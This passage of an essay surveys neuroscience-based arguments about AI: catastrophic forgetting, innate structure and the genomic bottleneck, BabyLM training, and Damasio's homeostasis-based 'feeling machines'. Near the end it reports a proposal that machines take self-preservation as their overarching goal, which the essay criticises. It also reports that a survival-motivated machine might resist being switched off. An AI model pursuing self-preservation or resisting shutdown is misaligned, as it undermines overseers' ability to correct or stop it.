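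For example, a single weight might have a best value of 0 for the old task and 1 for the new one, with *L_B = ½(θ − 1)²*, *F* = 4 and *λ* = 1. The slope of the total is then *(θ − 1) + 4θ*, which is zero at *θ* = 0.2. The weight moves only a fifth of the way to 1, adding 0.08 to the error on the old task and leaving an error of 0.32 on the new one. Without the penalty, it would move to 1 and add 2 to the old task's error. A weight that mattered less to the old task, with *F* = 0.25, would move to 0.8. The method relies on large networks having enough unimportant weights for most of the new learning to happen in them.

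Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested elastic weight consolidation on handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed way for each task. Networks trained the ordinary way forgot the old tasks. Penalizing changes to every weight equally preserved the old tasks better but left too little freedom to learn new ones. With elastic weight consolidation, a network learned a long series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of test and confirmed the benefit, though the method made networks slightly worse at learning new tasks.

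The Atari test was harder. The team trained one network on ten games in turn and scored it from zero to one on each, with one point for reaching human level. With ordinary training the total stayed below one. With the new method the network learned several games, though it scored lower than ten separate networks would have. The team found that its estimates of *F* understated how much some weights mattered.

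This result supports the neuroscientists' mild claim that brains contain useful ideas for AI, since an idea from the brain helped. But it weakens their claim that a machine needs a separate fast store, because most of the protection came from a rule about individual weights inside one network. The Atari agent still had short-term replay buffers, though, and a component that identified which game it was playing.

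### How language models avoid the problem

Language model developers have mostly worked around catastrophic forgetting. During pretraining they mix text on all subjects, which amounts to the interleaved training of the penguin test on an enormous scale. After release they normally keep the weights fixed, so new experience cannot damage old knowledge.

In-context learning lets the model use new information only while it remains in the input. For longer periods, developers give models external memory, which doesn't change their weights. A program can save the model's notes to files and load them in a later session. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and inserts relevant passages into the model's input.

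These techniques have limits. Suppose a model can take in a million tokens at once and an assistant built on it reads and writes 100,000 tokens a day. After ten days the input is full, and the program has to discard or summarise something. Saved notes help only if the program finds the right one when it is needed and the lesson can be put into words. A person who has spent months repairing engines has usually learned much that would be hard to write down.

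People often compare a language model to a patient with amnesia who relies on a notebook. But the amnesic patient HM could still learn some skills through practice, even though he had trouble remembering new events. A model with fixed weights does not improve through practice in this way, although it can read better instructions.

### Forgetting in today's models

Forgetting returns when developers fine-tune a finished model, that is, train it further. Hossen, Siddika and colleagues (2026) write in *CRAFT* that language models often forget earlier tasks when they learn new ones in sequence. Their method leaves the original weights unchanged and learns small adjustments to the model's internal activity. Similar tasks share an adjustment, and a penalty keeps each new task from changing it too much. Models trained this way forgot less than models trained with strong versions of LoRA, a common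 technique that trains a small set of extra weights.

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different parts of language models during further training to find where forgetting occurs. It was concentrated in the output embeddings of tokens that were rare in the new text, as many tokens from other languages are in Korean text. Output embeddings are the weights a model uses to score each token as a possible next one. A small change to the training procedure removed between 39 and 68 per cent of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, and training was unstable in the eighth. The models ranged from 160 million to 12 billion weights. Combined with replay of old data, the change removed about 80 per cent of the forgetting in one test on Korean. This suggests that much of the forgetting in language models has a fairly narrow and treatable cause, although a good part of it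 remains and replay still helps.

Replay requires data from earlier training, which people who fine-tune someone else's model often do not have. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) examines one way around this, which is to have the model generate its own data to replay.

The most encouraging results come from robotics, where vision-language-action models turn camera images and instructions into movements. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that large pretrained versions of these models forgot little when they learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning, with no special protection against forgetting. They also remained good at learning new tasks. Forgetting returned when the researchers removed either pretraining or reinforcement learning. The paper's explanation is that supervised training pushes a model towards the actions in its examples, even if the model was very unlikely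 to produce them before. Reinforcement learning changes the model less because it builds on actions the model already tends to produce.

Pretraining had shown promise much earlier. French cites a 1993 study by Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington in which catastrophic interference disappeared once a network had first been trained on a random sample from a highly regular domain. This fits well with the later finding that familiar kinds of information are safe to learn quickly. But *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) notes that pretraining has reduced forgetting in language models without eliminating it. It also warns that conclusions from small networks trained from scratch may not carry over to large pretrained ones. That warning applies to McCloskey and Cohen's experiments with sums and to much of the later research.

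### Is lasting learning still a barrier?

Some researchers think models need to learn by updating their weights while in use, a view summed up by the title of *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026). A new employee gets better at a job over months, and what they learn changes how they approach problems that nobody has written notes about. A model that reads the same notes every morning can use their contents but has not become more skilled. If general intelligence includes the ability to master an unfamiliar job, such a model lacks part of it.

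The opposing case is that a machine does not have to learn as people do. Developers can replace a model every few months with one trained on newer data, and supply newer information through context and files in the meantime. A model that already knows a lot may need far less new learning than a person would. The robotics results suggest that lasting updates will become easier as models grow, though a few training runs on chosen tasks are much less demanding than years of unsupervised learning on the job.

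The disagreement is over whether any important cognitive task requires learning that is too extensive, or too hard to put into words, for notes and context. A test would give people and models a job unlike anything in the training data and compare how they improve over several months. If the models levelled off while the people kept improving, the objection would still stand. Good performance on tasks that take a few hours can't settle the question, because people don't have time to learn much in a few hours either.

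### Whether the theory was right about machines

The theory of two learning systems has some claim to success. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) finds language models "strikingly similar" to it, with in-context learning corresponding to the hippocampus and the weights to the neocortex. Before language models succeeded, Kumaran and colleagues had already likened the hippocampus to the external memory of the neural Turing machine, an experimental network that learned to write to a separate store and read from it. *Latent learning* (2025) argues that a memory for individual episodes complements learning in the weights because it lets a system reuse its experiences flexibly.

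But the similarity is incomplete, because in the theory the fast system trains the slow one, whereas in a typical language model nothing passes from the context into the weights. Some experimental systems try to add this step. *EVAF* (2026) describes a language model with two memory stores that selects which experiences to consolidate into its weights. The paper takes this arrangement from the theory but states that the system is not a model of human cognition.

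The brain itself may also not divide the work so sharply. *Semantic and episodic memories in a predictive coding model of the neocortex* (2025) describes a simulated neocortex that could store individual examples without a hippocampus, but only a limited number. The paper gives this limit as a reason to have a hippocampus as well.

The finding that networks forget under focused training still holds, though large pretrained models forget less than the early networks did. Engineers have partly met the claimed need for both a fast and a slow system by adding a component, since context and files now do some of the fast system's work. This gives little support to the idea that a machine must resemble a brain. "Two learning systems" is loose enough to describe a trained network with a folder of text files, and engineers had good reasons to save text in files that were unrelated to the hippocampus.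 A single network would refute the two-system claim if it learned new and surprising facts from one exposure, kept them for years without damage to the rest of its knowledge, and used no separate store.

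## Innate structure and the genomic bottleneck, from 2018

From 2018, critics also questioned how networks start out, before any learning. Engineers usually give a new network random weights, while an animal begins life with brain wiring that already lets it do some things. If animals learn quickly because of that inherited wiring, a network without it might need impractical amounts of data, or might never learn some things.

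Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the ingredients of a mind as a formula:

*cognition = f(a, r, k, e)*

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate ways of representing the world, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. A blank slate would have no *r* or *k* and only a minimal *a*, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. No learner can be completely blank, because every learning method favours some generalisations over others (its inductive bias), so the dispute is over how much to build in. Marcus thought AI researchers had come to prefer building in as little as possible, and he cited evidence that animals are born with much built in. Newborn babies can tell speech from closely matched artificial sounds, and newborn chicks can tell the movement of living things from other movement.

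### What DeepMind built into AlphaZero

DeepMind's results in board games seemed to count against Marcus. In 2017 the company announced that its program AlphaGo Zero had reached superhuman strength at Go "starting *tabula rasa*", without studying any human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, also mastered chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

Marcus answered that neither program was a blank slate. Both used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of possible moves and replies and tallies how well each branch turns out. DeepMind's programmers wrote this procedure rather than leaving the network to discover it. They also supplied the rules, the board layout and convolutional layers, which recognise a pattern of stones wherever it appears. AlphaGo Zero's training exploited the symmetry of the Go board, but the programmers left this out for chess, where a rotated position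 means something different. Marcus found it ironic that DeepMind had built trees into its best programs, when linguists such as Noam Chomsky had long said that children need innate machinery for handling trees.

DeepMind's earlier Atari network had no tree search and received no rules, so it was closer to a blank slate than AlphaZero. Marcus assumed that it could not have mastered Go, and inferred that AlphaZero's added structure explained part of its strength. The inference is plausible, but DeepMind had not published a test of the Atari network on Go, and Marcus only suspected that it had tried one. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without receiving their rules. It still relied on a built-in tree search, the component Marcus had stressed most.

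In a 2017 debate with Yann LeCun, Marcus had proposed ten things that an AI system might need from the start, including representations of objects, an understanding of causality and a capacity to weigh costs against benefits. LeCun replied that none of them had to be innate. Marcus admitted in his paper that nobody had searched systematically for the innate knowledge that would help most across many kinds of problem, and he called it an open question whether AGI needed machinery like ours. But he thought it likely that different tasks would have their own innate requirements, and for understanding language he suggested operations on syntactic trees. Language models have gone against that expectation. Transformers have built-in features such as attention, but their designers do not build in any grammar.

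### Animals that need little practice

Zador made the biological case at greater length in 2019. He began with an image system that had needed ten million labelled examples for its training. A child would have to receive one every three seconds, day and night, to collect as many by her first birthday. (Zador rounded the year down from about 3 × 10⁷ seconds to 10⁷, which makes it one every second.) Children clearly do not learn to recognise things this way, so many AI researchers concluded that children must have some powerful method of learning from unlabelled experience.

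Zador doubted that this was the whole explanation, because many animals have less time to learn than children. Squirrels only a few months old leap between trees, colts walk the day they are born, and spiders can hunt from the start. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. When mothers of one species raised the young of another, the young still dug burrows like those of their biological parents, so they can't have learned the design from their foster mothers.

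Natural selection should favour such abilities. Zador imagined one species that has 98 per cent of its adult competence at birth and another that has 50 per cent and needs a month to learn the rest. If their adult abilities are equal, the first species will displace the second, because more of its young survive and they breed sooner. Learning is more useful when the environment changes faster than a species can evolve. Animals combine innate abilities with learning. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see any, but they have to learn which face belongs to whom.

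There is strong evidence that much animal behaviour is innate, but what this implies for general intelligence is less clear. Zador himself called humans an outlier that may spend more time learning than any other animal. Humans, whose abilities AGI researchers want to reproduce, also depend least on being competent at birth. Zador's answer was that human intelligence depends on brain mechanisms that evolved earlier. He knew of no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks, and he thought language and reasoning might be fairly easy to add once those earlier mechanisms were in place.

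### How much wiring fits in a genome

Innate behaviour depends on the brain's wiring, and the genome has to supply the instructions for it. Zador calculated whether the human genome could list every connection in the brain.

The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides. Each is one of four kinds, so it can carry two bits:

*3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.75 gigabytes*

Zador rounds this up to one gigabyte, about 8 × 10⁹ bits. It is an upper limit, because the genome also specifies the rest of the body.

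The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. To say where one connection goes, the genome would have to pick out one neuron among 10¹¹, and that takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. The full list would need

*10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits*

Dividing this by 8 × 10⁹ gives about 500,000, so the list is too long for the genome by a factor slightly below the "six orders of magnitude" that Zador states. The difference is unimportant, and the ratio would pass a million with a few thousand connections per neuron.

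The genome of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is large enough to specify every connection in its nervous system. The worm has 302 neurons, and a complete table of their connections would take about 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold about 200 million. Its wiring is nearly the same from one individual to the next. In a mammal, the genome can only give rules from which the wiring develops. These rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" would wire up a grid of any size, and much of the cortex may consist of one basic circuit repeated many times. Zador calls the genome's limited capacity the genomic bottleneck.

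The calculation does not show how much of human ability is innate. One of Zador's own examples of a short rule is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. A genome containing such a rule would specify a learner, which would acquire the skill through practice. The same figures also limit how much innate knowledge a person can have. Any detail in an adult's wiring that a gigabyte of instructions does not determine must come from experience or chance.

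It also does not follow that a learner without such rules must stall. The bottleneck restricts what parents can pass on to their offspring, whereas an engineer can copy every weight of one network into the next. Zador knew this, and suggested that the restriction might be an advantage. With so little room, the genome would have to keep only wiring rules useful in many situations, and these might generalise better than a complete copy. He pointed out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so humans could have evolved a larger one.

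### A small network that generates a larger one

Zador and three colleagues at Cold Spring Harbor tested this idea in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024). They used a small network as the "genome" of a larger one. Every neuron in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair generates all the large network's weights.

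Training alternates between the two networks. The large one trains on its task for a while, and the small one then learns to reproduce the resulting weights. Its imperfect copy becomes the starting point for the large network's next round of training. In the image experiments, the team repeated this cycle 500 times, then tested the large network using the weights produced by the small one, its "genome", before any further training.

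| Task | Size of large network relative to its "genome" | Accuracy before practice | Accuracy of an ordinary network after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

A network with random weights would get about 10 per cent right on either task. The method also worked on two Atari games. In BeamRider, the large network played almost perfectly at the start even when its "genome" was about 3,500 times smaller.

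The results on generalisation were mixed. Networks that started from the "genome" for handwritten digits learned to recognise pictures of clothing somewhat more slowly than random ones. Shuvaev and colleagues thought the digits were too simple to teach a network anything general about images. The "genome" for colour photographs helped networks learn to read house numbers as much as copying all the weights did, although it contained 92 times fewer values. When the team used this "genome" to transfer only the first layer, networks reached 50 per cent accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy of that layer. Transferring only the last two layers slowed learning.

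The benefit was clearest with HalfCheetah, a simulated animal that earns rewards for running forwards. Ordinary networks often learned to tumble along or slide on their backs. Networks generated from a "genome" about five times smaller ran normally from the first attempt. When the researchers increased gravity by half, these networks did badly at first but recovered much faster than direct copies of ordinary ones, which had to unlearn tumbling or sliding.

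The experiments give some support to Zador's suggestion that a bottleneck helps generalisation, though only on certain tasks. They did not show that innate structure makes a network learn faster on the task it evolved for. To the team's surprise, the photograph networks improved along the same curve as ordinary ones but started further along it. The compression was also modest compared with the brain's factor of several hundred thousand, though larger networks might allow more, because the required size of the "genome" grows slowly with the number of neurons.

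### Language models and the four-year-old

In 2019 Zador wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old on most dimensions, including language, reasoning and common sense. This was a fair description of the networks of the time. It is a forecast only when combined with his conclusion that a machine able to do what we do would have to follow the brain's design principles. His doubts about scaling, slightly later in the paper, concerned the skills of animals.

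The forecast failed for language. Zador told Middlebrooks in 2024 that he could no longer stump GPT-4 with questions like the one about spaghetti shoelaces, and that ChatGPT gave a reasonable answer to almost anything one could ask in words. He concluded from this that language is in some sense a closed system, much as adding whole numbers only gives whole numbers. He attributed the transformer's success mainly to how well it suits current computer chips.

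Reasoning and common sense are harder to score. Zador mentioned the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. Models solved the standard version but often gave the same answer when the details changed. Critics such as Marcus treated this as proof of a deep flaw, while Zador thought many inattentive people would make the same mistake. Later models do well on reasoning tests that no four-year-old could attempt. The evidence therefore contradicts the 2019 statement for language, and for as much of reasoning and common sense as can be tested in writing. This conclusion doesn't cover the common sense a child uses to handle objects and move around a room.

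Scaling played a large part in this, since developers got from the weak language models of 2019 to GPT-4 mostly by training bigger transformers on more text. Zador had recommended aiming for a mouse's abilities first and expected human abilities to be within easy reach after that, but machines became fluent in language before they could match a mouse.

### Pretraining in place of evolution

Zador's paper also contains the basis for a reply to its own argument. He describes an animal's abilities as the product of two nested loops. In the outer loop, evolution selects among brains over many generations, with the number of offspring as the reward. In the inner loop, each animal learns during its own life. Evolution has not shaped a network that starts from random weights, so its training has to achieve what both loops achieve for an animal. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be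 about as accurate a name for this training as "supervised learning".

The same reasoning applies to pretraining. A pretrained language model is far from blank, and what it then picks up from a conversation or from further training might be the counterpart to a child's learning. The critics would be right that a good learner needs a rich starting point, but backpropagation on text, rather than genes, could provide it. Shuvaev and colleagues made a similar substitution when they used backpropagation in place of evolution.

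Marcus had already dismissed an early version of this reply. He complained that calling evolution a form of learning stretches the word so far that rock formations might count as learned too. He saw evolution as a way to build machinery with prior knowledge in it, not as an alternative to prior knowledge. But pretraining also builds prior knowledge into machinery, so his objection to the word "learning" does not show that pretraining cannot substitute for evolution.

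A more serious difficulty is that pretraining and evolution supply different things. Evolution drew on the lives of quadrillions of animals, far more experience than any collection of text contains. But almost none of those animals had language, and what they passed on had to fit in a genome. A newborn inherits at most a gigabyte of instructions and no English, while a pretrained model starts its first conversation with English, dozens of other languages and much of what people have written in them. Pretraining therefore also replaces most of what a child gains from growing up and going to school, and it is fair to ask how much less data the child needs for that part.

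### Learning from as few words as a child

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares the roughly 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3, a language model from Meta, with the 100 million words that a 13-year-old may have heard. The paper puts the gap at three to four orders of magnitude, but these figures give a ratio of 150,000, or about five orders of magnitude. Tokens are somewhat shorter than words on average, so the ratio in words is a little lower.

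Since 2023, researchers have tried to narrow this gap in the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest to train the best language model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder category. The fourth contest kept both limits and added a category for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

The contest's main test of grammar, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) compared results from several years in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. The best model scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million, while individual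 people score around 90 per cent. Children have roughly adult grammar by age five, when they have heard about 50 million words.

The models did much worse on the constructions that linguists use to argue for innate grammar. To turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", because it belongs to the main clause. A learner relying only on word order might move the first and say "is the boy who smiling is happy?" Small models hardly beat chance on tests of question formation, and increasing their training text from 10 million to 50 million words did not help. Even so, Bazin and colleagues conclude that the results neither prove nor refute the need for innate, language-specific biases, and show only that present models do not reach human level when trained on as many words as a child encounters.

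The comparison also favours the models in one respect, because most of them go through their text several times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. Since 2025 the rules have allowed ten passes, or a billion words in total in the larger category. On the other hand, a child can see what people are talking about and notice who is speaking. The contest has a category for models that learn from pictures as well as text, but it has attracted few entries and none has beaten the organisers' own models, so there is little evidence on how much sight would help.

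Small models come closest to large ones in grammar. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report that some entries did about as well on BLiMP, a grammar test, as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They scored below both that model and people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. They also did much worse than children in a study of whether models notice when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for instance by giving an irrelevant answer.

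In-context learning did not develop reliably. Charpentier and colleagues cite research finding that the internal mechanisms behind it appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times the contest's upper limit. This fits the idea that pretraining partly plays the role of evolution, since a network seems to need very long initial training before it can learn anything quickly. It also means that nobody has yet produced a network that learns quickly after training on only as many words as a child encounters.

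Inductive bias does matter at this scale. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) says that taking some inspiration from how people acquire language can improve learning. But the most obvious imitations of childhood have been disappointing. Putting simple sentences before complex ones has not consistently helped, and models trained on speech to children do about as well on BLiMP as models trained on Wikipedia. The most effective entries changed the network's design or its training objective. One, for example, concentrates on the words that are hardest for the model to predict. Progress has not been steady, since no 2025 entry in the main 100-million-word category beat the previous year's winner.

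Marcus and Zador were therefore right that animals, and children in particular, learn from far less data than these networks do. This limits what machines can do only where developers cannot compensate with more data. They can for English, because people have written so much of it. But for some of the languages in BabyBabelLM, a multilingual collection of texts suitable for children, researchers have assembled only about a million words. A model can apply some of what it learned from other languages, but it has less data on the features specific to such a language than a small child who grows up speaking it.

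## Homeostasis and feeling as requirements for intelligence, from 2019

Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist at the University of Southern California, asked why anything should matter to a machine, whereas Marcus and Zador had asked what a network should contain before it learns anything. An animal must keep its temperature, blood sugar and water within narrow limits to survive, and this regulation is called homeostasis. Damasio holds that feelings such as hunger and pain are the mental side of this regulation, and that intelligent behaviour depends on these feelings.

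### Patients who reason well and decide badly

Damasio's view grew out of work with patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower front of the brain. According to *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*, such patients keep average intelligence and memory but make bad decisions in daily life and give little thought to long-term consequences.

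His explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis, is that these patients have lost the use of certain bodily signals. When a choice turns out badly, the body reacts, and the ventromedial cortex links that reaction to the situation. In a similar situation, the link revives the reaction, which steers the person away from that choice, often before they can say why. The patients can still compare their options, but they no longer get this warning.

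Damasio and his colleagues tested this with the Iowa gambling task. A player starts with $2,000 and draws 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay about $100 a card, but their penalties leave the player $250 worse off after ten cards. The other two pay about $50 a card, but their smaller penalties leave the player $250 better off. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad deck, which the researchers detected by measuring how well their skin conducted electricity. The patients chose badly and, as *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* recounts, sweated after wins and losses but not in anticipation of them.

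The main criticism is that healthy players may simply work out which decks are good. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players in more detail and, according to *Emotion-based learning*, found that those who chose well could also say enough about the decks to explain their choices. In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (2013), Fernie and Tunney asked players what they knew after every ten cards and recorded their skin conductance throughout. Most players knew something about the decks by about the 20th card, but their anticipatory sweating did not differ between good and bad decks at any stage. A later experiment, *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, changed the odds during play and also did not find the predicted bodily signals.

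Defenders reply that somatic markers need not be unconscious or replace reasoning. They also cite other kinds of evidence, as *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* notes. The experiments on healthy players don't explain why the patients decide badly either. But even if Damasio is right about people, brain damage shows only what human brains rely on, and another kind of decision-maker might manage without somatic markers.

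The hypothesis allows for this. *Unconscious knowledge* explains that Damasio and his colleagues think the brain often skips the bodily reaction and uses a stored substitute, through what they call the "as-if body loop". A machine could presumably store such a substitute too. AlphaZero's network, for example, estimates each side's chance of winning from the board position, which gives the program a quick judgement of good and bad without a body.

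### The proposal for feeling machines

Kingson Man and his university colleague Damasio applied these ideas to AI in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They observed that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals they are. They proposed machines that would have to look after themselves. These could be soft robots, which are built from flexible materials. A soft skin can tear, and it can also carry sensors that register the damage.

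Their argument has five steps, which differ a good deal in how much support they have.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Organisms survive in an unpredictable world by regulating their internal states | Well established |
| Feelings express the state of the body and play a critical part in guiding behaviour | Argued from human evidence, some of it disputed |
| An intelligent machine should likewise have self-preservation as its overarching goal | Assumed, by analogy with organisms |
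| A machine that regulated itself might gain motivation and a way to evaluate its behaviour, much as feelings provide in animals | Offered as a possibility |
| Such machines would work better across a range of environments | A prediction, which they later tested in a simple form |

The third step is the weakest, because how well a machine pursues a goal doesn't depend on whose goal it is. AlphaZero became extremely good at three games, even though DeepMind's programmers chose its goal of winning and it isn't harmed by losing. Self-maintenance also doesn't produce much intelligence by itself. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low is regulating an internal state it needs to keep working, but it isn't very intelligent.

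### A network that regulates its own learning

Man and Damasio tested their prediction with Hartmut Neven of Google in *Need is All You Need* (2022). They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and let those digits change its learning rate, the step size *η* in the backpropagation formula. Digits from 0 to 4 lowered the rate and digits from 5 to 9 raised it.

At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the program could "ingest" the current digit or reject it. Suppose the learning rate is 0.005 and the network labels the digit a 7. Ingesting it would raise the rate to 0.0055. The program trains two simulated copies of the network on recent images, one at 0.0055 and one at 0.005, then checks how many of those images each copy gets right. If the copy trained at 0.0055 does better, the program ingests the digit and adopts the higher rate.

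The researchers changed the environment by repeatedly swapping the labels of two randomly chosen digits, so that, for example, every 0 was labeled a 9 and every 9 a 0. They compared the self-regulating network with one that had a constant learning rate and one whose learning rate drifted randomly, running each condition 20 times.

With no swaps, the constant-rate network was the most accurate. The self-regulating network was only slightly less accurate at up to about 10 swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 images, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance (10 per cent), while the self-regulating network kept improving. The self-regulating network also recovered quickly when rapid change followed a calm period. But it tended to keep its learning rate high after calm returned, which may have made it less accurate then. The general pattern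 was the same with pictures of clothing.

This shows that adjusting the learning rate helps when the right answers keep changing, but not that vulnerability helps. Only the self-regulating network had the advantage of a program that tried out each change on a copy before adopting it. A program could do similar trial runs without any digits affecting it, by trying a slightly higher and a slightly lower rate every 100 images and keeping whichever worked best. Man and colleagues did not make that comparison, so it is unclear whether the benefit came from vulnerability or from the trial runs. They also did not compare their method with Adam, a standard way of adapting step sizes during training. They argued that such methods rely on past errors that are out of date once the labels have changed.

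The procedure as written also protects the network from the risk that was supposed to make it adapt. Man and colleagues wrote that if the network mistook one digit for another, it could mispredict the digit's effect on itself. In their published pseudocode, however, the change in learning rate depends on the label the network assigns, whether or not that label is correct. If the network mistakes a 2 for a 7 and the program ingests the digit, the network gets the higher learning rate that a 7 would bring.

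### Consciousness, agency and competence

Researchers who tie minds to living bodies make different claims about AI, though they are often grouped together as sceptics. Some claims concern consciousness, some agency (whether a machine has goals of its own) and some competence (what it can do). Man and Damasio's 2019 paper touches on all three.

Damasio's most recent public statements are mainly about consciousness. In *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (Nautilus, 2026), an interview about his new book, he argued that consciousness comes from feelings about the state of the body, which reach the brain through the brainstem. He cited patients who lost consciousness completely after brainstem damage. He thinks his friend Francis Crick was wrong to insist that consciousness must come from the cerebral cortex. Asked whether a vulnerable body could make an AI conscious, he said it could, "but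 not like our consciousness". These claims don't imply that an AI without a body will fail at any particular task.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, separates intelligence from consciousness, as Buonomano does. He writes in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that AI systems can reasonably be said to have some form of intelligence because they can do things. He makes his academic case about consciousness in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, a forthcoming journal article. On his account, the brain's primary function is to keep the body alive, and emotions and moods arise from its predictions about the body's condition. He suspects that consciousness depends on being alive, and doubts that ordinary digital computers can have it. He calls this a minority view and admits he has no decisive argument for it. Because his view concerns consciousness,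 a machine that did every cognitive task people can do would not contradict it.

Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, also traces consciousness to feelings that arise in the brainstem. But in *The Hidden Spring* (2021) he outlined how engineers might build a conscious machine, so he does not think life is required. His theory has some bearing on competence, because he thinks feelings help an animal choose what to do when it has no ready-made response.

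Luiz Pessoa, a neuroscientist at the University of Maryland, made a claim about competence in a 2017 article, *Do Intelligent Robots Need Emotion?* He argued that emotion and cognition are too closely interwoven in the brain for engineers to add emotion as a separate module, and that an intelligent robot should combine them throughout its design. He was giving design advice and did not name a task at which other machines must fail. Karl Friston's related argument that language models are passive is mainly about agency.

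### Competence without a body to maintain

Damasio has also continued to support the claim about competence. He co-wrote *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper on language models that also process images or video. It describes "internal embodiment", a lasting model of one's own internal states, as "required for models to move beyond token associations toward human-level generalization".

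The paper's most concrete evidence comes from point-light displays, in which about a dozen dots mark the joints of a human body. People see the figure at once, but Google's Gemini 2.0 identified one display as a constellation. Later versions recognised an upright figure, but even Gemini 2.5 Pro failed when the display was rotated by 20 degrees. Kadambi and colleagues expect better training and design to fix many such failures. That concession weakens their case, as does the fact that the models had already improved on upright figures without acquiring any internal states to regulate.

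A second paper co-written by Damasio, *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025), gives a reason why vulnerability might help. An animal can suffer damage it cannot undo, so to survive for long it has to keep its options open. The paper measures those options by "empowerment", roughly how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. An agent that can reliably bring about any of four outcomes has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If an injury leaves it only two, it has 1 bit, and a dead agent has none because it can no longer affect anything. An agent that tries to keep its empowerment high over a long period should have to learn how the world works, and that knowledge should carry over to new situations better than narrow habits would.

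This is a plausible account of why animals are adaptable, but the paper proposes it without testing it. An engineer could also give a program the goal of keeping its options open without putting it in any danger. Christov-Moore and colleagues themselves suggest studying the idea in simulations, where injury and death are only changes to numbers. If simulated danger is enough, a machine needs a certain kind of training rather than a living body.

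Christov-Moore and colleagues also hope that shared vulnerability will lead machines to care about others. But in one simulation they cite, agents that had to maintain themselves and could see each other's condition helped only when the partner's condition counted as part of their own need. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a machine motivated to survive might resist being switched off.

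Language models with no body to maintain have become good at writing, programming, mathematics and answering questions in many fields. This contradicts the idea that broad competence requires a system to have something at stake. It does not settle the stronger claim about human-level generalisation, since researchers disagree about whether any machine has achieved that. A defender could also argue that language models may resemble Damasio's patients, who did well on tests, and may show their weakness only in long, loosely defined work without feedback.

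Another defence is that these systems do have needs of a sort, because reinforcement learning rewards them. The comparison has some basis. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) gives the usual formula for a reward based on need:

*rₜ₊₁ = β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)*

Here *D* is the distance between an internal state and its ideal level, and *β* sets the scale. Suppose an agent's ideal energy level is 10, its current level is 6, a meal adds 3 and *β* = 1. The meal reduces *D* from 4 to 1, so the reward is 3. If the agent is already at 10, the same meal takes it to 13 and the reward is −3. An ordinary reward for eating would be the same in both cases, but standard reinforcement learning can train an agent on either kind of reward.

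Reward in a typical language model is a very weak form of need, because developers supply it during training and a low score doesn't impair the model's ability to act. Hunger, by contrast, weakens an animal, which makes it harder to find food. Man and colleagues stress this circularity when they distinguish their method from reinforcement learning. But using this distinction to defend the theory makes it harder to test. If any reward counts as a need, almost every trained agent has needs and the theory rules out very little, but if only the circular kind counts, the success of language models is evidence against the theory.

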